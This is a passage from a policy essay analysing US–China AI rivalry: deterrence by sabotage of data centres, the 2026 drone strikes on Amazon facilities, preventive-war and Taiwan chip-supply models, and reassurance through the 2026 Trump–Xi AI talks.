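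Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines do not have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested where that line lies. States could clarify their limits through talks or, if those failed, through small acts of sabotage as warnings.

This is a fair answer to the demand for an exact threshold, but a power grid failure is easier to recognise than the AI equivalent. Everyone would know if the American grid failed, whereas the United States and China might disagree about whether a recursion had begun. A small act of sabotage would also be a poor warning if the target mistook it for a technical fault or blamed someone else. The claim that MAIM does not need attribution is therefore true of sabotage meant to delay a project, but not of sabotage meant as a warning.

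MIRI would draw the red line earlier, at things outsiders can see, such as advanced chip factories or the concentration of chips in data centres. That would make monitoring easier, but much of the ordinary AI industry would then cross the line. Governments would have to threaten force over data centres that also run office software and train medical models.

### Whether an attack would delay a project for long enough

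Developers can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy, rebuild a damaged site or move their work elsewhere. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them.

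Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state which reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it. Hendrycks and Khoja have far fewer targets in mind, the few giant sites that train frontier models. Their view fits current data centres better, but the number of sites could grow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who see deterrence as a possible alternative to racing, think MAIM would weaken once developers no longer needed large data centres.

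An earlier RAND critique by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr argued that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to abandon its project, because the state loses the project whether it gives it up or carries on and is sabotaged.

Some illustrative numbers show how certain sabotage would have to be. Suppose that success is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 10, and sabotage stops it with probability *m*. Compared with giving up, which is worth 0, carrying on is worth:

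100(1 − *m*) − 10 = 90 − 100*m*

The state gives up only if *m* is above 0.9. If the saboteur also inflicted damage worth 50 whenever it stopped the project, carrying on would be worth 90 − 150*m*, and the threshold would fall to 0.6. This is why MIRI expects MAIM to shift from denial, which only makes the project fail, towards punishment, which is more likely to start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could help even if it failed to stop a determined state. The state would have to spend money on protection, it might choose slower and safer methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. These results would be useful, but they fall well short of deterring every power from trying.

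The delay a rival would need to cause also depends on the size of the lead. Chinese models are three to six months behind the best public American ones, so a six-month setback could let China draw level. If the bloc gained the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants, China would need two to four such setbacks. A longer lead would therefore push a rival that chose sabotage towards more frequent or more violent attacks.

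### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, after a major American and Israeli assault on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A drone also landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it, as Fortune (2026) reported. Amazon said the strikes had damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply.

Amazon divides its UAE region into three zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Iranian drone strikes took two zones offline and that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon. About 60 services were disrupted, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. The disruption affected banks, payment systems, ride-hailing companies and food delivery. Amazon warned that recovery would be "prolonged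 given the nature of the physical damage", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider. The attack supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that data centres are large, exposed targets. Backup zones protect customers well against a fire or power cut at one site, but much less well against an enemy that hits several sites at once.

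The strikes are weaker evidence that sabotage could stop a bid for superintelligence. They reportedly disrupted ordinary cloud customers, not a frontier training run, and most of the bloc's frontier data centres are in the United States, far beyond the range of Iranian drones. The bloc's Gulf partners are more exposed. Qatar and the UAE bring money and energy to Pax Silica, but any chips the bloc places there will be within Iran's reach.

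Iran was also already at war, so its decision is weak evidence of whether China would attack data centres in peacetime, or of how Washington would respond if it did. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists the lack of any precedent for physical attacks on civilian AI projects as one reason to doubt that China would carry one out. The strikes weaken that reason somewhat, at least for states already at war.

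### Whether retaliation would stay limited

Hendrycks and Khoja use the American nuclear warning about cyberattacks as proof that vague threats can deter. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar warning in the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as a reason for China not to attack American data centres. If the warning has protected the power grid, it might protect AI projects too, and then the United States could pursue superintelligence without much fear of sabotage. The example therefore supports MAIM's critics more than its defenders.

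Physical attacks would be riskier still. Delaney notes that the United States might not be able to tell whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a conventional or nuclear warhead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes it as hard to imagine that China or the United States would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over "ostensibly harmless activity", and calls it doubtful that either could eliminate the other's AI programme. It also says that leaders could miscalculate in a crisis if they had to absorb huge streams of AI-generated data and decide quickly.

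Mazarr and his RAND colleagues fear that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right that a frightened state might attack even without a MAIM policy. But governments that adopted one would plan and prepare for such attacks, which could make an attack more likely during a false alarm.

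Delaney has quantified the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the potential saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that its attacks would delay American development by at least six months. If the attacks caused such a delay, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives his overall figure of about 25 per cent. The other rows of the table follow from the same estimates.

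| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects to, but does not delay the United States by six months | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |

These are one researcher's guesses. They imply that in two out of five cases in which China carried out a serious attack, the United States would refuse to give way, and the two countries could end up in a wider war. The overall figure does not show this danger. Delaney's first estimate may be too high for the present, since Chinese leaders probably do not yet expect AGI to be decisive.

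RAND's *Infinite Potential* summarises six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants received intelligence reports during a crisis and advised the US president on what to do. Participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive American response. Six games cannot predict what a real government would do, but the result fits Mueller's warning against overselling AGI's military potential.

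### Making AI harder to disable

The Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026, calls for AI systems resilient enough to ride out an attack. If a country's systems can keep working or recover quickly, an enemy has less reason to attack, and the country has less reason to panic if attacked. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to avoid disaster however AI develops, and to keep as many options open as possible.

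Under Mazarr's similar proposal for resilience, the United States would disperse, conceal and defend parts of its AI infrastructure, keep spare capacity, and prepare society to function through disruption. It would also promise not to attack China's AI projects, collect better intelligence on them, and invest enough to avoid falling behind. Mazarr argues that MAIM misreads the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate, not on a constant threat to strike first.

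The two approaches give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because they think vulnerability restrains each side. Mazarr favours protection because he thinks vulnerability tempts an attacker.

The better advice depends on what AI can do. If AI is one important technology among many, a well-protected data centre is like a protected missile silo and should calm both sides. If superintelligence would let its owner disarm everyone else, a protected project is more like a missile shield, which Jervis counts as offensive, and rivals would want to act before the project was finished.

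Mazarr's strategy suits the world he expects, in which superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly and there is no single moment at which one side could impose its will. It is less convincing if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about a recursion, in which AI speeds up its own development, because rivals would then have little reason to rely on a promise of restraint from a state that might soon be able to ignore it. The United States could reduce this risk by first protecting the systems that everyone needs in a crisis, such as power grids, banks and military communications. That would make the country harder to coerce without making its most advanced training projects look like an attempt to escape all outside pressure.

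### When theft makes an attack less likely

A rival that expects to obtain the finished model has less reason to destroy the project. Delaney makes this point about China, which could stay close behind by stealing weights even if its own developers fell back. One reply to Wildeford and Delaney's article says stealing weights is arguably a kind of maiming attack, because it also shrinks the leader's advantage. Stalin's spies played a similar role during the American nuclear monopoly.

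Stolen weights are useful only to a state with enough chips to run them, however. The condition for disruption used earlier for Russia, *dL* > *c*, can include this. As before, an attack lowers the chance of a loss *L* by *d*, at a cost of *c* in retaliation. Let *t* be the chance of stealing the model and *k* the share of the loss that having it would remove. An attack then makes sense only if:

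*dL*(1 − *kt*) > *c*

The table uses illustrative values of 100 for *L* and 30 for *c*.

| Situation | *d* | *t* | *k* | Value of attacking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak security, rival has many chips | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 26 | Hold back |
| Tight security, rival has many chips | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 46 | Attack |
| Weak security, rival has few chips | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 44 | Attack |
| Tight security that also makes sabotage less effective | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 23 | Hold back |

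Tighter security can raise or lower the risk. The same defences that keep spies away from the weights also keep saboteurs out of the training run, so a rival may lose both options. It may then give up, or it may turn to physical attacks, which good cybersecurity cannot stop. Delaney says that someone who wants MAIM to work should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of security, since rivals could then neither watch a project nor interfere with it quietly.

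Chip controls leave China with less compute, which makes a stolen model less valuable to it and weakens one of its reasons to leave American data centres alone. Securing model weights and restricting chips, the bloc's two main ways of protecting its lead, could together make an attack more tempting than either would alone.

This does not make weak security a good policy. A thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards and use it for hacking, and criminals might also obtain it. Theft would also keep the race close, which, in Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, gives the leader a reason to cut corners on safety. A bloc that secures its weights could partly offset the added danger by giving rivals another way to learn about its projects and sharing some of the benefits.

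Russia gains much less from theft than China does because it has so few advanced chips. It could still study a stolen model and run it on a small scale, but could not use it to keep pace with the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja think that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting their development.

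## Preventive war and pressure on Taiwan

A state that can neither catch up with a rival nor sabotage its projects could still go to war before its position gets worse. This would be a preventive attack, meaning one intended to stop an expected shift in power. In a pre-emptive attack, a state strikes an enemy that it believes is about to attack. China has reason to fear an American lead and the means to fight over it. The most likely place for such a war is Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and which makes most of the bloc's advanced chips.

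### When a promise is not enough

James Fearon, who doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power, also wrote the standard account of why states fight. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that because war destroys things both sides value, there should always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. One reason they may miss it is that a rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future power, which is known as a commitment problem. The state can offer generous terms today, but nothing holds it to them once it is stronger. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war this way even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is.

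A simple version has two states disputing a prize worth 1. The declining state would win a war with probability *p*₁ now and *p*₂ later. War costs it *c*, and *d* is the weight it puts on the future, between 0 and 1. Fighting now is worth *p*₁ − *c*. If it waits, the most its rival can offer is the whole prize until power shifts, which is worth 1 − *d*. After that the rival needs to offer only what the weaker state could get by fighting, which is *p*₂ − *c*, or nothing if that is negative. The declining state therefore attacks if:

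*p*₁ − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d* · max(0, *p*₂ − *c*)

The table uses illustrative numbers, with *d* at 0.9.

| Situation | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *c* | War now | Waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decline | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.325 | Wait |
| Larger decline | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.28 | Attack |
| Collapse, with a risk of nuclear war | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Wait |
| Collapse of a state that is already weak | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Wait |

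With these values of *p*₁ and *d*, no decline, however large, leads to war once *c* reaches 0.4. The last row shows that a state has little to gain by fighting before it weakens further unless it has a fair chance of winning today.

Leaders may choose war without being sure that their chance of winning will collapse. Suppose *c* is 0.2 and the state thinks its chance of winning will fall from 0.5 to 0.1 with probability *q*, and otherwise stay the same. Waiting is then worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3(1 − *q*), or 0.37 − 0.27*q*. War now is worth 0.3, so the state attacks if *q* is above about 0.26. A Chinese leadership that doubted AGI would be decisive, as it probably does now, could still reach that figure after one alarming demonstration, but the cost of war would hold it back.

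The condition assumes that power shifts once and permanently, and that the stronger side offers the weaker side only what it could get by fighting. A bloc that wanted Chinese trade, or whose members restrained Washington, might offer more, making waiting more attractive. The condition also assumes that war settles the dispute. Bombing a data centre would not, since after suffering the consequences of the attack, the attacker might face the same choice again once the owner had rebuilt.

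### The RAND study of preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether AGI could create the conditions for a preventive attack in their RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They name four variables that shape a decision to attack.

| Variable | How it applies to AGI |
|---|---|
| **The expected shift in power** | The danger is greatest if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages that arrive quickly and last |
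| **How well an attack would work** | Frontier data centres are exposed, but their owners can rebuild or move the work |
| **What an attack would cost** | Covert sabotage is cheap, while missile strikes on a nuclear power risk a general war |
| **Whether conflict seems inevitable** | A rival that expects the winner to make extreme demands has less reason to wait |

The bloc's advocates have the most direct effect on the last variable. A Chinese leader who expects an American victory to end Communist Party rule would treat a later confrontation as certain.

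Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The condition above suggests why. Suppose the only country with AGI would win a war now with probability 0.8, and expects this to fall to 0.5 when its rival catches up. If *c* is 0.2, war is worth 0.6 to that country and waiting is worth 0.37. It would attack unless *c* were at least 0.7, because it has good odds now and a strong position to lose by waiting.

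This finding implies that the dangerous moment could come after the United States had won the race, when American leaders would be tempted to stop China from building its own AGI. A Chinese planner who accepted this finding would have one more reason to prevent an American monopoly on AGI.

In his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discussed the later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, and asked whether advisers should tell policymakers how powerful AI might become if believing it makes them more likely to attack. Clark calls this a trap. Silence would hardly work, however, because company leaders and presidents already talk publicly about winning the race.

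### What nuclear weapons do to the calculation

Two essays from September 2025, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain why the risk may be low. In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, Fearon argues that AGI would not make a well-armed nuclear state easy to conquer or coerce. North Korea has 7 per cent of the US population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. By the same logic, explosive economic growth in America would not let American troops march into Beijing.

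Fearon compares wars between conventional powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. A serious dispute between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can win even with a weaker army. If so, AGI would lower *p*₂ in the condition for war less than its enthusiasts expect, and *c* would be very high throughout. Fearon concludes that decisive "wonder weapons" are too unlikely to justify intensive arms racing or pre-emptive attack.

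Fearon also objects to how people argue about superintelligence. If they can assume it has any power the laws of physics allow, he argues, then no defence is possible and the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing to build it first would make no sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. The weak point in his case, which he concedes, is that leaders might act on exaggerated beliefs. He thinks a premeditated nuclear strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

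In *Averting Attacks Against AGI Development*, Karl Mueller argues that AI could give leaders a motive to attack, but that they would also have to conclude that force was better than the alternatives. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 despite poor prospects because its leaders thought the status quo was worse, and Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in AI would feel the same. He adds that they might have no interest in attacking, either because they expected to put AGI to better use even if Americans reached it first, or because they doubted that Washington could control what a private laboratory had built.

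The threat of retaliation deters a large missile strike on American data centres much better than it deters a small cyberattack or the bribing of an engineer. American nuclear and conventional forces make a missile strike very risky, and the attacker could not hide its identity. Strong defences may not discourage the smaller attacks either because, as Mueller points out, an attack that takes few resources can be worth trying even if it will probably fail. On this reasoning, sabotage is a more likely response than war.

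Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. Some American generals wanted to strike the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, but they never persuaded their government.

### An American proposal to consider striking China

The possibility of a preventive US attack on AI became public news in September 2026. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that Jacob Stokes, a former national security official, wanted Washington to prepare for military action against Chinese data centres if China was about to reach AGI first. It quotes him as saying, "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions."

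CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which Stokes published on 27 August, is more cautious than the headlines. It recommends that American officials rehearse a simulated crisis to learn when and how they would act to keep China from building AGI. It also advises preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. Its options include diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and strikes. Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French report *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. But at an online event in early September, he urged the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions.

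The report's own conclusion that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance" weakens the case for force. The report argues that a state would still have to turn AGI into useful weapons and products at a reasonable cost. If that takes years, a country that came second would have time to respond without using force. The arms analyst William Hartung called it extremely reckless to strike data centres over how China might or might not use them, and warned of a war between two nuclear powers.

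Chinese media covered the proposal. The Chinese-language news site 华侨网 acknowledged that a think tank does not decide American policy, but argued that open discussion of strikes was itself poisonous. Kankan News, a Shanghai outlet, interviewed Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai AI Research Institute under a headline that attributed the proposal to American anxiety. A former official's report is weak evidence of what Washington would do, but better evidence that the pressure toward preventive war can affect either side, since a respected American analyst considered it while the United States was still ahead.

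### How much of the world's AI depends on Taiwan

China could slow American AI by attacking Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in January 2026 that Taiwan made 97 per cent of high-end chips. Other estimates are lower because they use broader definitions. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group found that Taiwan had 69 per cent of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres in 2022, and South Korea the rest. For the processors that train frontier models, O'Keefe's figure of 90 per cent is still a reasonable approximation.

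Once a processor is made, a factory has to join it to stacks of memory, a step called advanced packaging. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that both fabrication and packaging take place largely in Taiwan. TSMC's first Arizona plant has made advanced chips since late 2024, but in 2025 Nvidia still had to send its Arizona-made processors to Taiwan for packaging. The packaging company Amkor plans to start production at a large Arizona plant in 2028.

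*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2 per cent of US GDP. Much of that investment would sit idle without Taiwanese processors.

### From pressure to invasion

China could interfere with Taiwan in several ways, which would affect the supply of compute at different speeds. A quarantine is a law-enforcement operation in which coast guard ships inspect or turn back some traffic. A blockade is an act of war that uses armed forces to cut off all traffic.

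| Chinese action | Effect on the bloc's compute | Effect on China's compute |
|---|---|---|
| **Coercion:** drills, cyberattacks, trade penalties | Little at first; companies move production abroad sooner | Little |
| **Quarantine** | Small for some weeks, since finished chips mostly leave by air; larger if fuel deliveries slow | Some loss if the bloc responds with sanctions |
| **Blockade** | New supply largely stops within weeks or months; installed chips keep working | Loses Taiwanese-made chips, but Huawei's production continues |
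| **Invasion** | As in a blockade, but probably for years | As in a blockade, with heavier sanctions and war damage |

Taiwan is vulnerable to a blockade because it imports nearly all its energy. *Lights Out?* (2025), a report on 26 war games by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that without new deliveries the island's natural gas would run out in about ten days, its coal in seven weeks and its oil in twenty weeks. Chip factories need constant power, so they would face power shortages long before Taiwan ran out of food.

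Capturing Taiwan's chip factories would probably not help China much. They depend on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American software, and on engineers who might leave or refuse to work. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML, the Dutch supplier, could remotely disable its most advanced machines if China invaded. China could more realistically gain by denying the chips to others.

### Whether AI gives China more reason to act

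The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025) that export controls remove one of Beijing's reasons to leave Taiwan's chip factories alone. If AI confers great power, and the United States can buy Taiwan's best chips while China cannot, a halt in production would hurt China much less than the United States. The American rule on renting chips abroad has the same side effect, because it removes another way for China to benefit from Taiwanese production.

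In an illustrative example of how much China might gain, the bloc starts with 100 units of compute and adds 70 a year, 60 of them from Taiwan. China starts with 15 and adds 10 a year, half of them from Taiwanese-made chips that it buys, smuggles or rents.

| | Start | After three years of normal supply | After three years without Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bloc** | 100 | 310 | 130 |
| **China** | 15 | 45 | 30 |
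| **Bloc's advantage** | 6.7 times | 6.9 times | 4.3 times |

A cut-off would narrow the bloc's lead considerably but not end it, and would leave China with a third less compute than it would have had in peace. That makes sense for a government that cares only about its relative position. But Beijing says it wants AI to improve its factories and hospitals, and a government with that aim would lose a great deal by giving up compute to hold back a rival.

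Closing Taiwan's factories would also be slow to take effect, because chips already in American data centres would run for years and companies would still receive those in transit. If the United States were six months from a decisive breakthrough, the closure would come too late to stop it. If the breakthrough were five years away, a cut-off could matter a great deal, but China would have less reason to risk war and more time to try other methods.

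New plants abroad will make Taiwan a less valuable target. TSMC expects about 30 per cent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips to be in Arizona once it completes its expansion there. In the example, if the bloc could get 30 of its 70 units a year elsewhere, it would have 190 units after three years without Taiwan and a 6.3-fold advantage, so China would gain almost nothing. The transition is itself risky, because a Chinese leader who wanted to use the chokepoint would have to do so before the new plants opened. Taiwanese officials also fear that Americans will care less about defending the island once they need it less.

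China would suffer more than the United States in other ways. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10 per cent of its output. China's economy would shrink by 16.7 per cent in the first year and America's by 6.7 per cent. A blockade would shrink them by 8.9 and 3.3 per cent. China still buys about a third of its imported chips from Taiwan. These are mostly ordinary chips that export controls do not cover, used in phones, cars and appliances. Stockpiles of oil, grain and chips could soften a short disruption but not one that lasted years.

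Beijing's reasons for wanting Taiwan are much older than AI. The Communist Party has claimed the island since 1949. China's 2005 Anti-Secession Law, which does not mention chips, allows force if Taiwan secedes, if a major event brings secession about, or if the chances of peaceful unification are exhausted. A declaration of independence by Taiwan would probably do more to bring on a war than the release of any American AI model. AI might still affect the timing of a war that China was considering for other reasons, or make Washington more willing to fight for the island.

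### What war games and official assessments suggest

*The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), also by CSIS, reports 24 war games of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan set in 2026. In most of them, Taiwan, the United States and Japan defeated the landing but suffered heavy losses. The United States typically lost two aircraft carriers, hundreds of aircraft and about 3,200 troops in three weeks. China lost its amphibious fleet and around 10,000 troops. These results depend on Taiwan resisting and the United States joining in at once. If China came to doubt that the United States would do so, it would rate its chances much higher.

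Fearon notes that much better targeting through AI might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan, though he thinks dispersed and mobile missiles could offset this. The advantage would go to whichever side used AI militarily first, so each has a reason to watch the other's armed forces as closely as its laboratories.

*Lights Out?* warned Beijing not to expect small losses or low risk from a blockade, because both sides in its war games found the fighting hard to contain. CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology added nuclear weapons in a further 15 games. The pressure to use them was greatest when an invasion was failing and the Chinese players feared for the Communist Party's rule. This is the strongest reason to put *c* near 0.45 rather than 0.2 in the condition for war.

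American officials think China is preparing for a war over Taiwan but has not decided to start one. The Pentagon's annual report of December 2025 said that China expects to be able to fight and win such a war by the end of 2027. Later that month Chinese forces practised blockading the island's main ports. In March 2026, however, the US intelligence agencies assessed that Chinese leaders did not plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. If fear of American AI were driving Beijing towards war, one would expect to find a timetable, although an unpublished one could exist.

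### Taiwan at the 2026 summits

President Trump and Xi Jinping's meetings in 2026 gave China another reason to wait. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026) recounts that after the Beijing summit in May, Trump said arms sales to Taiwan could be "a very good negotiating chip". Other officials insisted that policy had not changed, but an arms package worth more than $14 billion was still held up in a White House review in early September. Harding, an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, expected Xi to seek further delay at the Washington summit later that month and to press Trump to move closer to China's position on Taiwan, but he did not expect a major shift by either side.

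If China can weaken American support for Taiwan by bargaining, it may expect its chances there to improve with time, whatever happens to its position in AI. Under the condition for war, waiting is then the better choice. But the same bargaining could lead Beijing to conclude that the United States would not fight, which would reduce the losses it expects from a blockade. Harding wants Trump to tell Xi that decisions on arms sales will follow Taiwan's needs and American law, and will not be open to bargaining.

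## Reassurance through crisis channels, transparency and verification

A rival has less reason to race, sabotage or go to war if it believes the bloc would not use a lead in AI against it. Presidents Trump and Xi had three chances to discuss this in person between May and November 2026. But a bloc that planned to dominate China would give the same assurances as one that did not, so Chinese leaders have to look for evidence that is harder to fake.

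### Why words do little and costly signals do more

Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, which called for slower AI development but also said that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*), met suspicion in both the United States and China. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese officials and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States.

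A costly signal is an act that a peaceful state can bear but that a state with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating. Suppose that China's trust is worth 20 to the bloc. A bloc that sought only security might lose 10, mostly in trade secrets, by opening its data centres to inspectors. A bloc that sought hegemony might lose 40, because inspectors could uncover its plans, so only the security-seeker would let them in. China would learn nothing from a gift that cost the bloc 10 whatever its aims, because both kinds of bloc would give it.

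Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) uses the end of the Cold War as its main example. In December 1988, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. A leader planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks.

The earlier Bayesian example left the rival with a 0.4 chance that the bloc sought only security. Now suppose the bloc opens its data centres to inspection. The rival thinks that a security-seeker would do this with probability 0.5 and a hegemon with probability 0.1. Its trust becomes:

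(0.4 × 0.5) ÷ (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.20 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 0.77

The table compares this with other things the bloc might do, using illustrative probabilities throughout.

| What the rival sees | Probability from a security-seeker | Probability from a hegemon | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promise of peaceful aims | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Data centres open to inspection | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.77 |
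| A refusal to open them | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Inspection, then more chip controls | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.69 |

A trust level of 0.77 exceeds the 2/3 threshold for the milder trust dilemma, but falls short of the 0.92 needed when being left behind would be catastrophic. Reassurance may therefore fail where it is most needed. To reach 0.92 with a single act, the bloc would have to do something 18 times as likely to come from a security-seeker as from a hegemon. Inspection is only five times as likely. A second, independent act as informative as inspection would raise trust to 0.94, but independent evidence is hard to find.

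### The three summits of 2026

Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results of the first official AI talks between the US and China, held in Geneva in 2024, as modest. The main advance came that November, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons.

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said they had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When CSIS analysts reviewed the meeting in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, Washington had issued no similar statement and China had given no date for the dialogue. Trump said only that they had briefly discussed shared safety standards. His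 trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they had not discussed chip controls.

In New York on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then proposed to Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", as quoted by Sedensky (2026) in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the United States again kept chip controls out of the proposal.

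At the Washington summit later that week, the two leaders agreed to set up the channel and a regular dialogue. The two governments' accounts nearly matched, except that the American one used the name "super intelligence". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also gave November. ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that China's foreign ministry said the two militaries would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications. Neither government explained what kinds of incident would call for an alert.

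On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

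The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differed more. Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. He called this a major achievement of the trip (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). In the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. That account mentions an action plan for relations in general, but no military pledge.

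China probably does not object to the principle, since its disarmament ambassador told a UN meeting in June that weapons should remain under human control. The omission could mean that Xi agreed only in general terms, or that Beijing did not want to publicise a commitment before officials settled its wording. Neither account mentions the incident channel starting work. By early December, the two countries had an agreed channel, a dialogue and a pledge that only one of them had described.

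### Global rules and the chip limits of November

Hours before he met Xi, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He then said that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). The Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026), instead describes him as opposing "globalist" regulation.

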